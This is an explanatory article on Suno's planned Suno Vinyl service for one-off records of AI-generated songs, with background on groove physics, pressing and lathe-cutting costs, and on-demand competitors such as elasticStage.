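# Suno Vinyl: the plan to put AI-generated songs on one-off records

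## What Suno Vinyl is and how a record holds music

Suno Vinyl is a planned service from Suno, a Massachusetts company whose software generates songs from written descriptions. A customer will pick songs they have made on Suno, design a sleeve, and receive a single 12-inch record of those songs for about $45 plus shipping. Suno announced the service in the first week of August 2026, according to Nakamura (2026) in *Suno Vinyl*. It opened a waiting list at the time and gave no launch date. A spokesperson said the company was exploring ways to give people physical versions of the music they create, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno muscles into vinyl market*. Searches on 6 December 2026 found no report of a launch, but they also found no news stories about Suno from after September, so the company may have opened the service without much notice.

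Press accounts from August differ on whether Suno Vinyl had launched. TechRadar's *Suno is now letting users press their AI music slop to vinyl* reported that it had. Suno's own page, quoted in Gizmodo's *Oh Great—AI Slop Is Coming for Vinyl*, read "Vinyl isn't live yet, but it's coming", and on 13 August *Suno launches service to press AI music onto vinyl* (Townsend, 2026) still described the service as not yet launched. Suno's page is the better source. No customer has reported receiving a record, so everything known about the product describes a plan.

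### How people make songs on Suno

Suno works in a web browser or a phone app. In Simple mode, the user types a description and presses a button. *How to Make a Song with Suno*, the company's own guide by Minvielle, gives the example "chill acoustic pop, 90 BPM, female vocals about new beginnings", where BPM means beats per minute. Advanced mode lets the user paste in lyrics or have the software write them, name the style and instruments, and mark which lines belong to the verse and which to the chorus. In either mode, Suno returns two versions of the song, usually within a few minutes. The user keeps one, or changes the wording and tries again.

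Suno returns a finished recording. The model generates the instruments and sung voice together as sound, so nobody has to sing or play anything, although users can upload their own recordings and build on them. Paying users can also edit songs, for instance by splitting one into as many as 12 stems, which are separate tracks for the voice, the drums and so on. A single song can run to 8 minutes before the user extends it, according to Suno's *Making Music*, a help page that predates the current models.

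Those current models, called v6, date from September 2026, and Suno developed them with the music companies Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) describes a standard v6, a less predictable v6-wild for musicians who want to experiment, and a faster v6-mini for people who do not pay. Users can now start from a picture, video or audio as well as text, and can ask in ordinary language for small changes, such as a new chorus or one different lyric. Suno still blocks requests for songs in the likeness of a known artist.

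Every song goes into the user's Suno library, the collection of songs stored in their account, and Suno says customers will choose a record's tracklist from it. The library includes songs made with older models. When Suno retired those models, it promised in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* that everything users had already made would stay in their libraries. Simpson (2026), in *A pressing matter*, pointed out that Suno's website did not make clear whether customers could also press recordings they had uploaded that were not AI-generated.

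The free plan allows about 10 songs a day on v6-mini and doesn't permit commercial use. The two paid plans include commercial rights, with up to 500 songs a month on Pro and 2,000 on Premier. CostBench's *Suno Free Plan 2026* (2026) lists Pro at $10 a month and Premier at $30. Suno's *Start making music for free* lists them at $8 and $24 a month for people who pay by the year.

Suno became a large company within about two years of opening its service to the public. On 25 February 2026 its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, wrote that more than 100 million people had used Suno, that it had 2 million paid subscribers, and that its annual recurring revenue (what current subscriptions would bring in over a year if nothing changed) had reached $300 million. Music Business Worldwide's report on the post, *Suno: We've hit 2M paid subscribers and $300M annual revenue*, noted that the Wall Street Journal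 had put annual revenue at $200 million the previous November. In June 2026 investors put in more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, up from $2.45 billion in November 2025, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026).

The user and subscriber figures are the company's own. The 100 million includes everyone who ever tried Suno, so it is a poor measure of how many people have a library they care about. The subscriber count is probably a better guide to the market for a $45 record. Revenue per subscriber is about $150 a year, or $12.50 a month, which suggests that most subscribers are on the cheaper plan. One record would cost them more than four months' subscription.

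### How a groove stores sound

A vinyl record stores music in the shape of its groove walls. Each side has one groove, which spirals in from near the outer edge towards the centre. Traditionally, a small chisel-shaped cutter carves the groove into a blank disc as the disc turns. An electrical signal carrying the music makes the cutter vibrate, so the groove comes out wavy.

Playback reverses the cutting process. As the record turns, the wavy walls of the groove move the needle the same way the cutter moved. Magnets and coils in the pickup turn those movements into a tiny voltage, which an amplifier makes strong enough to drive a loudspeaker. The process is the same for a Suno song and a studio recording, because both reach the cutter as the same kind of electrical signal.

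Stereo sound needs two separate signals, one for the left loudspeaker and one for the right, and a record fits both into a single groove. The groove is V-shaped in cross-section, with each wall at 45 degrees to the record's surface. The wall nearer the centre of the record carries the left channel and the wall nearer the edge carries the right. Alan Blumlein, an engineer at EMI in Britain, set out the idea in a patent application in 1931, and record companies began to sell stereo records of this kind in 1958.

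The cutter has to move up and down as well as from side to side to shape the two walls independently. If L is the left signal and R is the right, the sideways movement is proportional to L + R and the vertical movement to L − R. A singer in the middle of the stereo picture is equally strong in both channels, so L − R is zero and the cutter moves only from side to side. When a guitar plays only on the left, R is zero, so the cutter moves equally far sideways and vertically, which makes a diagonal. The diagonal is parallel to the right channel's wall, so the cutter leaves that wall smooth and records the guitar only on the left channel's wall.

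A long-playing record turns 33 1/3 times a minute, or once every 1.8 seconds. It spins at the same speed throughout a side, but the groove passes the needle more slowly towards the middle because each turn is shorter. Near the edge of a 12-inch record, about 51 centimetres of groove pass the needle every second. By the end of a full side, this falls to about 21 centimetres, so a second of music has to fit into less than half the length.

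This affects high notes most. A tone at 10,000 vibrations a second, in the range that makes cymbals and "s" sounds crisp, takes up about 0.05 millimetres of groove per vibration at the start of a side and about 0.02 at the end. Because of its width, the needle's tip follows waves that small less accurately, so the last song on a side tends to sound duller or more distorted than the first. Professional record planners often put a quiet song there, and someone choosing a tracklist from a Suno library would have reason to do the same.

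### Why loud or bass-heavy music needs more space

Neighbouring turns of the groove must not run into each other, or the needle can jump from one to the next. Higher volume and more bass both make the cutter swing wider, so each turn needs more room.

Volume is the simpler of the two. Raising the level of the music by 6 decibels doubles every swing. Bass takes a little arithmetic. The voltage from a pickup depends on how fast the needle moves, and a low note moves the needle back and forth fewer times a second. To reach the same speed, the needle has to travel farther on each swing. For a steady tone the relation is

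A = v / (2πf),

where A is the distance the needle moves to either side of its resting position, v is its highest speed and f is the number of vibrations a second. With v at 5 centimetres a second, a tone at 1,000 vibrations a second needs a swing of 0.008 millimetres to either side. A deep bass note at 50 vibrations a second needs one 20 times as wide, 0.16 millimetres.

That is far too much for the space available. Suno's stated limit of 46 minutes a record comes to 23 minutes a side if the customer divides the music evenly, and in that time the record turns about 767 times. The part of a 12-inch side that can hold music is roughly 85 millimetres wide, so each turn gets on average 0.11 millimetres, and the groove takes up about half of that. An untreated bass note would cut into the turns on both sides of it.

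Record makers deal with this by cutting the bass at reduced strength, and the amplifier restores it on playback. They all follow one agreed curve, named after the Recording Industry Association of America, the US record companies' trade body. At 50 vibrations a second, the curve makes the swing about seven times smaller, reducing the 0.16 millimetres to roughly 0.02. The curve also boosts high notes during cutting and lowers them again on playback, which reduces the hiss from the record's surface. Even after the correction, the bass note in this example swings nearly three times as wide as the tone at 1,000 vibrations a second.

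Bass that differs between the left and right channels also causes problems, because it moves the cutter up and down. A deeper groove is also wider, because its walls slope at 45 degrees, making it twice as wide at the surface as it is deep. If the cutter rises too far, the groove becomes too shallow to hold the needle. Engineers who prepare music for records therefore often blend the lowest notes of the two channels, so that the cutter moves only sideways to cut them.

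This forces a choice between playing time and volume. A 15-minute side needs 500 turns and leaves about 0.17 millimetres for each, 50% more than a 23-minute side. A customer who fills a record to the limit with loud dance music would have to accept a lower level, weaker bass or both, and would then hear more surface noise when turning up the amplifier. Machines can save some space by packing the turns closer together in quiet passages and spreading them out in loud ones, but a song that is loud throughout has few quiet passages where they can do this. Nakamura similarly warns Suno users that vinyl is "unforgiving of a loud, over-limited master". Limiting means holding down the loudest peaks of a recording so that everything else can be made louder.

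### Pressed, lathe-cut and on-demand records

To make a pressed record, a machine moulds it between two stampers, which are metal negatives of the record's two sides. To make a lathe-cut record, a machine cuts the groove directly into the finished disc, one copy at a time. An on-demand record can be made by any process, but the company makes it only after someone orders it, and the minimum order is one.

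"On-demand" describes how a record is sold, while "pressed" and "lathe-cut" describe how it is made, so an on-demand record can in principle be either. Most one-off records have been lathe-cut because a set of stampers costs about as much for one copy as for a thousand. Suno says it will sell single copies, each "a genuine pressed record, not a novelty cut", but it has not explained how it will do this for $45.

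## How records are pressed and cut, and why one copy was costly

The first copy of a pressed record is expensive because someone has to cut a master for each side and grow metal copies of it before the plant can mould any records. Later copies are cheap. Cutting each record on a lathe avoids the need for metal copies, but it occupies a machine for the full length of the music for each record.

### From the recording to the stamper

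A mastering engineer first adapts the recording to the groove, usually by softening harsh "s" sounds, blending the lowest notes of the two channels and matching the volume to the length of the side. Disc Makers, in *Custom 12-inch vinyl records*, recommends 18 to 20 minutes a side and no more than 22. National Audio Company, in *Vinyl Package Pricing* (2026), charges $65 extra for a side of 22 to 25 minutes. A Suno record filled to its limit would exceed Disc Makers' recommended maximum and be long enough for National Audio's surcharge.

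A cutting engineer then carves the music for each side into a separate lacquer, an aluminium disc with a soft nitrocellulose coating. *Hot Metal* (Daley, 2016) describes the process at Welcome to 1979, a Nashville studio with a restored lathe. The lathe's computer receives the music about a second early, so it can adjust the groove before a loud or quiet passage arrives.

Engineers cut a separate reference disc to listen to, because a needle would damage the finished master. In Tape Op's *Scott Hull*, the mastering engineer describes playing this disc on a turntable to check for distortion and excess noise.

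The master also deteriorates. Lacquer never fully hardens, and the grooves slowly flatten. The studio's cutting engineer, Cameron Henry, told Daley that a disc should be plated within 48 hours of cutting. Getting it to a plant took at least that long, and it could then sit for days or weeks collecting dust.

At the plating plant, technicians wash the lacquer, spray it with silver so that it conducts electricity, and lower it into a nickel bath. An electric current builds up a layer of nickel over about three hours. The technicians peel this layer off and usually throw the lacquer away. The nickel disc, called the father, is a negative, with ridges where the lacquer had grooves. They plate the father to make a positive with grooves, called the mother, then plate the mother to make a stamper. One mother can yield up to five sets of stampers, according to Daley.

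Any fault at this stage ends up on every record. Oil on the lacquer can cause audible defects, and dust causes ticks. If the bath gets too hot, the discs expand, which can produce pre-echo, a faint sound of the music just before it begins. Carelessly sanding the back of a metal disc leaves dimples in the front.

For small orders, a plant can use the father itself as the stamper. National Audio's cheapest package works this way, with a master cut in PETG, the plastic Suno says it will use for its records. Repeat orders cost the same as the first, presumably because there is no mother to make another stamper from.

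Estimates of how long a stamper lasts differ. *The optimization of a modern day record press* (Zaworski, 2021), a physics thesis from the University of Waterloo, gives an average of about 2,000 records. In Music Business Worldwide's *The vinyl business is only going to grow*, Steve Rhodes put it at less than 1,000, but he co-founded elasticStage, an on-demand company that competes with pressing plants. Gotta Groove Records (2024) includes the same plating package in every order up to 2,999 records, which suggests that its metal parts last longer than Rhodes's figure. The difference hardly matters to a customer who wants one record, because pressing it would use less than 1% of even a short-lived stamper's life.

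### Inside the press

PVC arrives at the press as pellets. A heated screw melts them into a thick puck, and the press squeezes the puck between two stampers. The paper labels go in at the same time and bond to the plastic without glue. Steam heats the moulds so that the plastic flows around the stampers' ridges, then cold water sets it. WHYY's *Going on the record with process for pressing vinyl* compares the process, including the quick trim around the edge, to making a waffle. Workers stack the trimmed records to finish cooling, and operators look at and listen to samples. Zaworski says each record takes 30 to 45 seconds.

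The timing of the press is difficult to get right. If the plastic does not flow fully into the groove, the record has nonfill, which looks like a grey patch and adds noise. Poor timing can also cause warps. PincheBolillo, a press operator writing on the Lathe Trolls forum, got much better sound by holding the plastic in the press for longer, but then had to rebalance the heating and cooling times to avoid warps and badly formed centre holes.

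Zaworski worked with the company that built the press to test how much these settings matter, pressing 419 copies of a record of tones and silences. The first run kept the settings steady, and the second varied temperatures, times and other settings. In measurements adjusted for how the ear hears noise, the settings made almost no difference. The PVC compound mattered most, but each run used a different compound, so other changes between the runs may have contributed.

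Zaworski also found that a damaged stamper added new clicks to one side of the records in the second run, so a careless mistake in loading a press can spoil every record pressed afterward with that stamper. Pressed records could be quieter than a test lacquer, which shows that copying through metal does not necessarily add noise at every step. *Giving vinyl a second life* (2026), from the record manufacturer GZ Media, reports blind tests in which engineers found no consistent difference between new PVC and blends containing recycled PVC.

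Before a full run, a plant can make test pressings, a handful of records from the real stampers for the customer to approve. A click at the same spot on every copy suggests a flaw in the lacquer or the metal parts, while a click on only one copy is more likely to come from the press or from dirt. National Audio charges $80 for up to 10 test pressings. Disc Makers usually leaves them out of orders of 100 to 300 records because they need a separate press set-up, but strongly recommends them for orders of 500 or more.

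With an order of one, the test pressing would be the product, and it would be made before the vinyl was flowing well. Stereophile, describing how it made its own Liszt LP, explained that vinyl reaches its best flow about 100 copies into a run, so a run of 20 to 50 never gets there. That isn't a firm rule, since the plant had already pressed a few hundred copies of the Liszt record and still had nonfill, where the vinyl doesn't completely fill the grooves. Still, a plant asked for one good copy would probably have to press several and discard most of them.

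### What a single pressed copy would cost

The price of an order is roughly

T(n) = F + vn,

where T is the total, F is the set-up cost, v is the cost of each copy and n is the number of copies. Two prices from the same list are enough to work out F and v.

National Audio's prices from 1 June 2026 are $11.69 each for 100 black 12-inch records and $5.56 each for 300, including printed jackets. The totals are $1,169 and $1,668, so 200 extra records cost $499:

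v = 499 / 200 ≈ $2.50

F = 1,169 − (100 × 2.495) ≈ $920

One copy would therefore cost about $922, roughly 20 times what Suno proposes to charge. The formula closely matches the other prices on the list. It gives $1,418.50 for 200 copies, and National Audio charges $1,420. At 1,000 copies, it is about 2% too high.

| Copies | Set-up cost per copy | Total per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $919.50 | $922.00 |
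| 22 | $41.80 | $44.29 |
| 100 | $9.20 | $11.69 |
| 300 | $3.07 | $5.56 |

The first two rows are hypothetical, since National Audio does not take orders that small. At these prices, conventional pressing falls below $45 a copy only when at least 22 people want the same record. The prices charged to customers include profit, so a factory's own costs would be lower. Even so, a company selling single records for $45 would need to avoid most of the set-up cost or find a much cheaper way to do the work.

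Other manufacturers' prices are similar. Precision's *Pricing & Quote Generator* lists 100 records at $1,419 and 300 at $2,119, including five test pressings. Those prices imply a set-up cost of $1,069 plus $3.50 a copy, though this formula is $50 too low for 200 copies. Disc Makers charges $999 for 100 records in simple jackets and $1,199 for 100 in jackets with a printed spine.

Much of the set-up cost goes on the master. Gotta Groove takes $400 off the price for customers who bring their own lacquers. Plating also needs expensive equipment. The Nashville studio paid $45,000 for its lathe and nearly ten times that for a new plating system. National Audio's budget package, with its PETG master and simpler plating, cuts the set-up cost to about $599 but leaves the cost of each copy at about $2.50, so a single record would still cost just over $600.

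In practice, someone who wanted one pressed record had to buy dozens. The smallest order on National Audio's list is 50 budget records for $723.50. Musicians hoping to sell their records also had to buy more than they might need. Siddens, in *Ditching the Pressing Plant*, puts a run of 300 at $2,000 to $3,000 upfront and describes labels ending up with a garage full of unsold boxes. Siddens runs a small label that switched to elasticStage, but National Audio's prices come close to that estimate once a label adds extras and shipping.

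### Cutting each record directly

Lathe cutting uses the same kind of machine that makes a lacquer master, but the customer gets the disc that was cut on it. Women in Vinyl's *A Beginner's Guide to Lathe Cutting* summarises the method from a longer guide by Spinner Town Blanks. The operator places a blank disc, usually PETG, on the turntable and warms it to about 30 to 35°C with a lamp, because cold plastic can tear. An amplifier sends the song to the cutterhead, where coils and magnets move a heated diamond stylus. As the stylus carves the groove, a suction tube removes the thread of waste plastic. The operator then cuts the second side and usually adds the labels last.

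Some lathes emboss the groove, pushing the plastic aside instead of removing it. Women in Vinyl describe embossed records as often mono and noisier, but Rich Flores, who embosses polycarbonate records in New York, claims that on a good lathe they sound as good as a lacquer, or close to it.

Either way, F falls to little more than the time needed to prepare the audio. The cost of each copy rises because the lathe cuts in real time, so a 40-minute album takes 40 minutes, plus handling. A hundred copies would take about 67 hours to cut, while a press could mould them in little more than an hour. This is why sawteeth's *Lathe-Cut Records*, an artist's introduction to the format, describes lathe-cut records as having no minimum order but a higher unit price.

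### Noise, volume, wear and consistency

Zaworski measured pressed records and a lacquer but no lathe-cut records, so comparisons between pressed and lathe-cut records rest mainly on reports from cutters and engineers. A lathe-cut record avoids noise from plating faults because the needle plays the original groove. But cutting can also cause surface noise, and Women in Vinyl list a worn stylus, the wrong stylus heat and waste plastic in the groove among the causes. Sonic Archives, which embosses its records, warns customers that they may hear slightly more noise and may need to turn up the volume, though it adds that this is not a fixed rule.

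The lower volume is plausibly due to the limited room for the groove to swing. Women in Vinyl give 50 to 70 thousandths of a millimetre as a common groove width on plastic blanks. On a 23-minute side, each turn gets about 110 thousandths, which leaves 40 to 60 for the swing. On many cheaper lathes, the operator sets the spacing of the turns and may have to choose one that suits the loudest passage and accept a shorter side or a quieter record.

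There is less evidence on wear. Reference discs cut in soft lacquer deteriorate after 20 to 25 plays, but PETG is tougher. Women in Vinyl says PETG has a good balance of flexibility and durability, but gives no measurements. A fair test would be to play lathe-cut and pressed copies of the same music hundreds of times with the same needle.

Pressing has the clearer advantage in consistency. Two copies from the same stampers start with the same groove shape, and listeners can catch a fault in that shape before the run begins. A lathe cuts every copy anew, so a stylus that wears down during the day can make the last record sound duller than the first. Automation can reduce this variation, but the operator still has to notice when the cuts start to change.

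### Why "lathe-cut" does not settle quality

Every cutterhead alters the sound in its own way. Simple ones turn the signal directly into movement, while more expensive ones use sensors to detect and correct errors in the movement as they cut. The operator can compensate for a simple cutterhead by making a test cut, comparing it with the original recording and adjusting the balance of treble and bass until the two match. In PS Audio's *How Does a Vinyl Record Even Sound Good at All*, the mastering engineer Lewis Hopkin says that many of the variables only become clear through test cuts, careful listening and correction.

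The equipment varies widely. Stereophile interviewed a hobbyist named Baumeister who cut polycarbonate sheets into 7-inch squares, drilled a hole in each and rubbed on a little car wax to reduce friction. A studio with a restored professional lathe and a calibrated playback system can sell its work under the same name.

Cutters have argued about how this affects their reputation. timinbovey (2018), in *Lathe Cut = synonymous with Crap*, defended low-fidelity mono records by comparing them to black-and-white photographs. Another member, Tremdall, replied that a customer who hands over a finished recording wants a faithful copy. When a third member posted a video of a lathe-cut record for comparison with a respected pressing, Tremdall, one of the format's harshest critics in the discussion, praised the lathe cut as "very quiet indeed", though with boomy bass. An online video is weak evidence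 of how a record sounds in a room.

Pressed records also begin on a lathe. On its website, elasticStage makes this point and says that the quality of the lathe and the skill of its operator are what matter. The passage is quoted in *ElasticStage = Lasers (By Their Own Claims)*, a forum thread that mushroomjesus started in January 2026. The company has a product to sell, but the cutters who dispute its other claims agree with it on that.

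## Records made to order one at a time, 2022 to July 2026

In October 2024 a London company called elasticStage opened a website that sells records made one at a time. A musician uploads an album and artwork, a fan orders a copy, and a largely automated factory makes that copy and mails it to the fan. The musician pays nothing upfront, and the fan pays about £25 to £35. SoundCloud and several other music companies have since offered the service to their own users. By the time Suno announced its plans, some musicians could already turn songs in their online accounts into one-off records.

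### From one-off discs to an automated factory

elasticStage grew out of an older cutting business. Its founders, Steve Rhodes and Werner Freistaetter, are Austrians who had both worked as recording artists and sound engineers. Freistaetter started Vinyl Carvers in 2002 to make single discs, mostly for DJs and people who wanted one or two songs on a record, according to The Next Web's *The vinyl industry is a mess* (2022). In Business Age's *Vinyl on demand*, an interview from September 2022, Rhodes said that Freistaetter's experiments with one-off records "became the foundation for the elasticStage technology". The founders registered the new company in May 2016, as Companies House's *Company Overview for ELASTICSTAGE LTD (10201820)* shows.

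Raising money was slow. Rhodes told Business Age that investment funds wanted to see sales first, but the company needed millions to print its first sleeve and a couple of million more to build a prototype record machine. It raised money from more than 80 investors, many of them small. A 2022 funding round brought the total to £3.5 million, according to New Atlas' *Vinyl production platform aims to treat listeners to master-quality records*. The backers included Paul Epworth, who has produced Adele, and Lewis Capaldi's manager, Ryan Walter.

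The company's early plans were much too optimistic. Printweek's *Tech start-up readies vinyl on-demand* reported that the company intended to make records by the next day. Rhodes told The Next Web that they would cost around £20 and that the company aimed to make a million in 2023 and ten million in 2024. Bdaily's *"Revolutionary" on-demand vinyl platform unveils new North West London HQ* covered the company's October 2022 announcement of a 10,000-square-foot site for production and research. The public launch came two years after that announcement.

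By June 2025 almost 20,000 musicians and other creators had joined, according to Cullen (2025) in *Entrepreneur UK's London 100*. Cullen does not say how many records they sold, and because joining is free, many members may never have sold one.

### Prices, royalties and delivery

elasticStage makes every record on demand. The musician chooses one of three prices for the same product, and a higher price brings a larger share. Hypebot's *elasticStage*, a guide for independent musicians, gives the first three columns below. The last is the price minus the royalty.

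| Price to the fan | Musician's share | Musician receives | elasticStage keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| £25 | 20% | £5.00 | £20.00 |
| £30 | 35% | £10.50 | £19.50 |
| £35 | 50% | £17.50 | £17.50 |

elasticStage keeps roughly the same amount at every price. Unless it loses money on the dearest records, it can make one copy, with a printed sleeve, for less than £17.50, or about $22 at Hypebot's exchange rate. Conventional pressing would cost about $922 for a single copy at National Audio's prices.

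Musicians can also buy their own records at 25% off, in boxes of 20 to 100. The lowest discounted price is £18.75 each, or about $24. Thirty of them would cost about as much as National Audio's smallest order, 50 budget pressed records, before shipping. Pressing is cheaper for most of the range from 50 to 300 copies, though Hypebot recommends elasticStage to musicians who can sell that many. Ordering records one at a time has the advantage that nobody has to guess how many will sell.

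Some companies reduce that risk by collecting orders before pressing. Diggers Factory runs campaigns of up to four months and needs orders for at least 100 records, according to Nakamura. Its customers can get their money back if a campaign falls short. Qrates, which offered a similar service, has suspended it because of financial difficulties.

According to Hypebot, elasticStage takes 10 to 15 business days to make a record, and delivery to the US or Canada adds 5 to 7 days, so an American buyer can expect to wait three to four weeks. That is much longer than the next-day service planned in 2022, but shorter than the three to six months that Hypebot gives as the usual wait for pressed records. One musician who ordered test copies in spring waited longer, about six weeks.

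### Vinyl as a feature of music platforms

elasticStage wanted to work with streaming services from the start. In 2022 it was already in talks with a major one, and it hired Raoul Chatterjee, a former SoundCloud vice president, as chief operating officer, Music Business Worldwide reported.

In July 2025 SoundCloud, a streaming service where musicians upload their own recordings, began offering elasticStage records to subscribers on its Artist Pro plan. Subscribers choose tracks from their SoundCloud accounts, add credits and artwork, and submit the release for review, according to Hypebeast's *SoundCloud and elasticStage Unveil Vinyl-on-Demand Initiative for Artists*. elasticStage then makes and ships each copy. Nakamura puts the price at about $39, depending on where the buyer lives.

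For the review, musicians must declare any samples, beats or guest performances they do not own and upload the licences, according to eCoustics' *SoundCloud On-Demand Vinyl Pressing is Coming*. Reviewers may also ask for a version of the recording that suits vinyl better. Access began with a waiting list, and Artist Pro costs $99 a year.

Nakamura reports that Amuse, a company that places musicians' songs on streaming services, added elasticStage records in February 2026. EmuBands, another distributor, offers them too.

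A platform that already has a user's recordings and account details, as Suno does, needs the user to make only a few more choices before it can make a record. SoundCloud's service is for musicians who want to sell to fans, while Suno plans to sell a record to the person who made the songs. Rhodes expected both kinds of customer. In 2022 he told Music Business Worldwide that even creators with no following would buy their own record, as would their parents and "their two friends in the pub". He joked that more people might one day make music than buy it.

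### How elasticStage makes a record

Rhodes says elasticStage makes a "first-generation master record for every customer" and uses no heat, stampers or PVC. "First-generation" means the buyer's needle plays the original groove, with no metal copies in between. Rhodes would not explain how the machine makes that groove.

A patent application probably describes how elasticStage makes its records. In early 2026 a member of the Lathe Trolls forum posted the Canadian version and identified it as elasticStage's. The European Patent Office's listing for *Record Production Devices, Systems and Methods* (2024) shows that the inventors first filed it in Britain in March 2021, and that the British patent office published the granted patent in October 2024. The system closely resembles elasticStage's in that it makes single PETG records from music people upload to a website and pays royalties to the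 songs' owners.

The US version, *Record Production Devices, Systems and Methods* (2023), describes software that first adapts the music to the groove by reducing bass that could make the needle skip and applying the standard recording curve. The user sees sliders for volume and playing time, and raising one lowers the other. The software then sets the spacing between turns of the groove. It compares sounds one turn apart, which will lie next to each other on the disc, and leaves extra room around loud ones.

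A robot places a blank disc, 1 to 2 millimetres thick, on a turntable. The machine charges the disc with static electricity, at about 17,000 volts, so the whole disc clings to the turntable. A clamp would hold only the centre, and such a thin disc could bend under the cutter. A diamond stylus cuts the groove at normal playing speed, typically in 15 to 20 minutes a side. Another device then removes the static, a vacuum clears away waste plastic, and the robot turns the disc over. Printers produce the sleeve and labels, which are matched to the record by order number.

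At that speed, one machine running day and night could make at most 36 to 48 records a day. Rhodes's target of a million in a year would have required roughly 60 to 75 machines. The savings come from labour, because one robot can tend several machines while they cut. The cutting itself is as slow as it is for a person at a lathe. elasticStage's factory may differ from the patent application, which covers several possible designs.

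### The dispute over lasers

In January 2026 mushroomjesus, who cuts records, argued on Lathe Trolls that elasticStage must use a laser. Mushroomjesus wrote that the company had said it neither pressed its records nor cut them on a traditional lathe. A groove has to be made either with a tool that touches the plastic or without one, so a laser seemed to mushroomjesus the only option left.

The idea had already appeared in a US patent from October 2021, *Method for producing a high definition analogue audio storage medium*, which describes using a laser to make either a playable disc or a mould for making records. But the argument fails if elasticStage cuts its records, and the company does not deny this on its help pages. Another forum member, Dub Studio, copied two of these pages into the thread. On one, the page that traces every record back to a lathe, the company also contrasts its records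 with those from cheap machines that sit on a DJ turntable, and claims to use a new technology that it "can't reveal".

Several cutters thought the records looked like lathe cuts. One who had received four called them ordinary lathe cuts in black PETG. The Shank, who makes cutting styluses, pointed to the start of the groove, where the tool leaves a recognisable mark as it enters the plastic. Later in the mushroomjesus thread, Dub Studio asked how a laser could shape one sloping wall of a groove without scorching the other. Another member, farmersplow, said lasers were not yet precise enough to cut plastic records.

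Many of these people compete with elasticStage or sell supplies to its competitors, so they have a reason to call its technology ordinary. But their claims fit the patent application, Freistaetter's earlier business and Rhodes's own description of making a master for every customer. elasticStage's records are almost certainly lathe-cut. Dub Studio, though critical of the company's secrecy, accepted that LPs on demand at such a low price were new.

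### How the records sound

Few independent reports describe how the records sound. Epworth said the records were largely indistinguishable from the original master in blind tests, but he is an investor, and New Atlas gives no details of the tests. The Next Web's writer received a prototype of a Dido album in 2022 and found it impressive, though not yet fully convincing.

Sockpuppet's *elasticStage*, a review on an independent musician's website, is more useful because the musician ordered two albums and knew how both should sound. The first, which the musician had mastered carefully, had the expected balance of bass and treble. The second, a loud mix adjusted by ear, had too much treble on vinyl, and some peaks sounded cut off. This suggests that loud digital songs may need preparation before they go on a record.

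Both albums had a lot of surface noise, which cleaning did not remove. The sleeves looked excellent, but the labels looked homemade, and one was off-centre. elasticStage later sent new copies in response to the review.

The noise may be related to cutting cold, since Rhodes says elasticStage uses no heat and the wrong stylus heat can make a lathe cut noisy. Nobody has published a test comparing elasticStage's records with heated cuts of the same music.

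Forum members reported other problems. A company that sells blank discs to cutters said a friend's acquaintance had cancelled a release because the records were quiet and noisy, though another member said a friend was very happy with the result. Dub Studio found that 5% of elasticStage's Trustpilot reviews gave one star, with complaints that included distortion, wrong songs and silent records. That figure covers only customers who chose to write reviews, so it does not show how many records are faulty.

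Some members also complained about wasted space. One described an 8-minute side on which the music filled only about a third of the surface. Eight minutes takes 267 turns, so a third of the usual 85 millimetres gives each turn about 0.11 millimetres, the same spacing as a full 23-minute side. The machine could have spread the groove out and cut it louder. Another member said a 20-minute side had filled barely a third of the record, which Dub Studio had good reason to doubt. If that means a third of the space for music, each turn would get about 0.04 millimetres, less than the usual width of a groove.

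Dub Studio worried more that elasticStage could make and sell a record that nobody had listened to. SoundCloud's review should catch some mistakes in the music before cutting, but it cannot catch a fault in the finished disc.

### Other companies that sell single records

The table below compares elasticStage with three other services. The prices, playing times and delivery times for Vinylify and Freestyle Vinyl come from Nakamura's August 2026 comparison. Freestyle Vinyl's *what are lathe cut records* (2024) describes that company's process, and Vinylacy describes its own.

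| Service | Price of one record | Playing time | Material | Stated process | Time to make or deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| elasticStage | £25–£35 plus shipping | Varies | PETG | A new master for each customer, details secret | 10–15 business days plus shipping |
| Vinylify | €99 including shipping | 15 minutes a side | Not stated | Lathe-cut | 4–5 weeks |
| Freestyle Vinyl | From $29.99 | 22 minutes a side (12-inch) | Described as vinyl | Lathe-cut | Ships in 1–3 weeks |
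| Vinylacy | Not stated | Not stated | PVC | Pressed | Not stated |

Freestyle Vinyl looks cheapest, but $29.99 is its starting price and may apply only to its 7-inch records, so a 12-inch may cost more. The company says it has made more than 50,000 lathe-cut records, which suggests that many people wanted small orders without elasticStage's automation. Vinylify charges much more for a single record, though the price falls to €79 each for two to four and €69 each for five or more.

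Vinylacy's claim is harder to assess. The company says it presses personalised records in heavy PVC, and contrasts them with grooves cut into plastic "plates". If it made a conventional master and stampers for each customer, its costs would run to hundreds of dollars a record. It may have found a cheaper way to make a mould, or it may press blank discs and cut the grooves afterwards, in which case only the blank disc would be pressed. Vinylacy does not say on its website whether it uses either method.

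People also use "pressed" loosely. Printweek called elasticStage's process "a new way of pressing", and Nakamura describes the company's records as "genuinely pressed", although Rhodes says it uses no stampers. So a seller's use of "pressed" is weak evidence of how it makes a record.

### AI songs on records before Suno Vinyl

People were having AI-generated songs cut onto records before Suno announced its service. Early in 2026 mushroomjesus, a record cutter who objects to AI music, reported receiving "way more" such songs "than ever before" and said the results sounded terrible. The post dates from the first days of February at the latest, so the increase covered only about five weeks. The report comes from one cutter and includes no numbers.

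The same post predicted that an ordinary person would soon make a song with AI and have a closed, automated system turn it into a record, with "No human on either end". Six months later, Suno announced a service much like that, although its users still have to describe the songs they want and choose which ones go on the record.

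## What Suno announced in August 2026

The Suno Vinyl page was public by 4 August 2026, the date of a stored copy of Stefan Wyeth's article for Gearnews, a music-equipment website. Nakamura places the announcement in the first week of August, so it probably came between the 1st and the 4th, more likely on Monday the 3rd or Tuesday the 4th than over the weekend.

Nearly everything known about the product comes from that one web page, which had a "coming soon" badge and a waiting-list form. The only other statement from Suno in the August coverage is a spokesperson's short comment to Music Business Worldwide. Most news stories repeated the same few facts from the page, so they do little to confirm what Suno said.

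### The planned order

The customer picks up to 46 minutes of songs from their Suno library. They then design the front and back of the sleeve and the two labels, using their own artwork or pictures from Suno. Suno makes, checks and ships the record. According to Wyeth, the customer can choose the delivery address, so a gift could go straight to the recipient.

The record is a 12-inch black PETG disc with a full-colour printed sleeve. Customers cannot choose the colour or the plastic. Suno gives the price as "~$45 + shipping", so the final price may differ.

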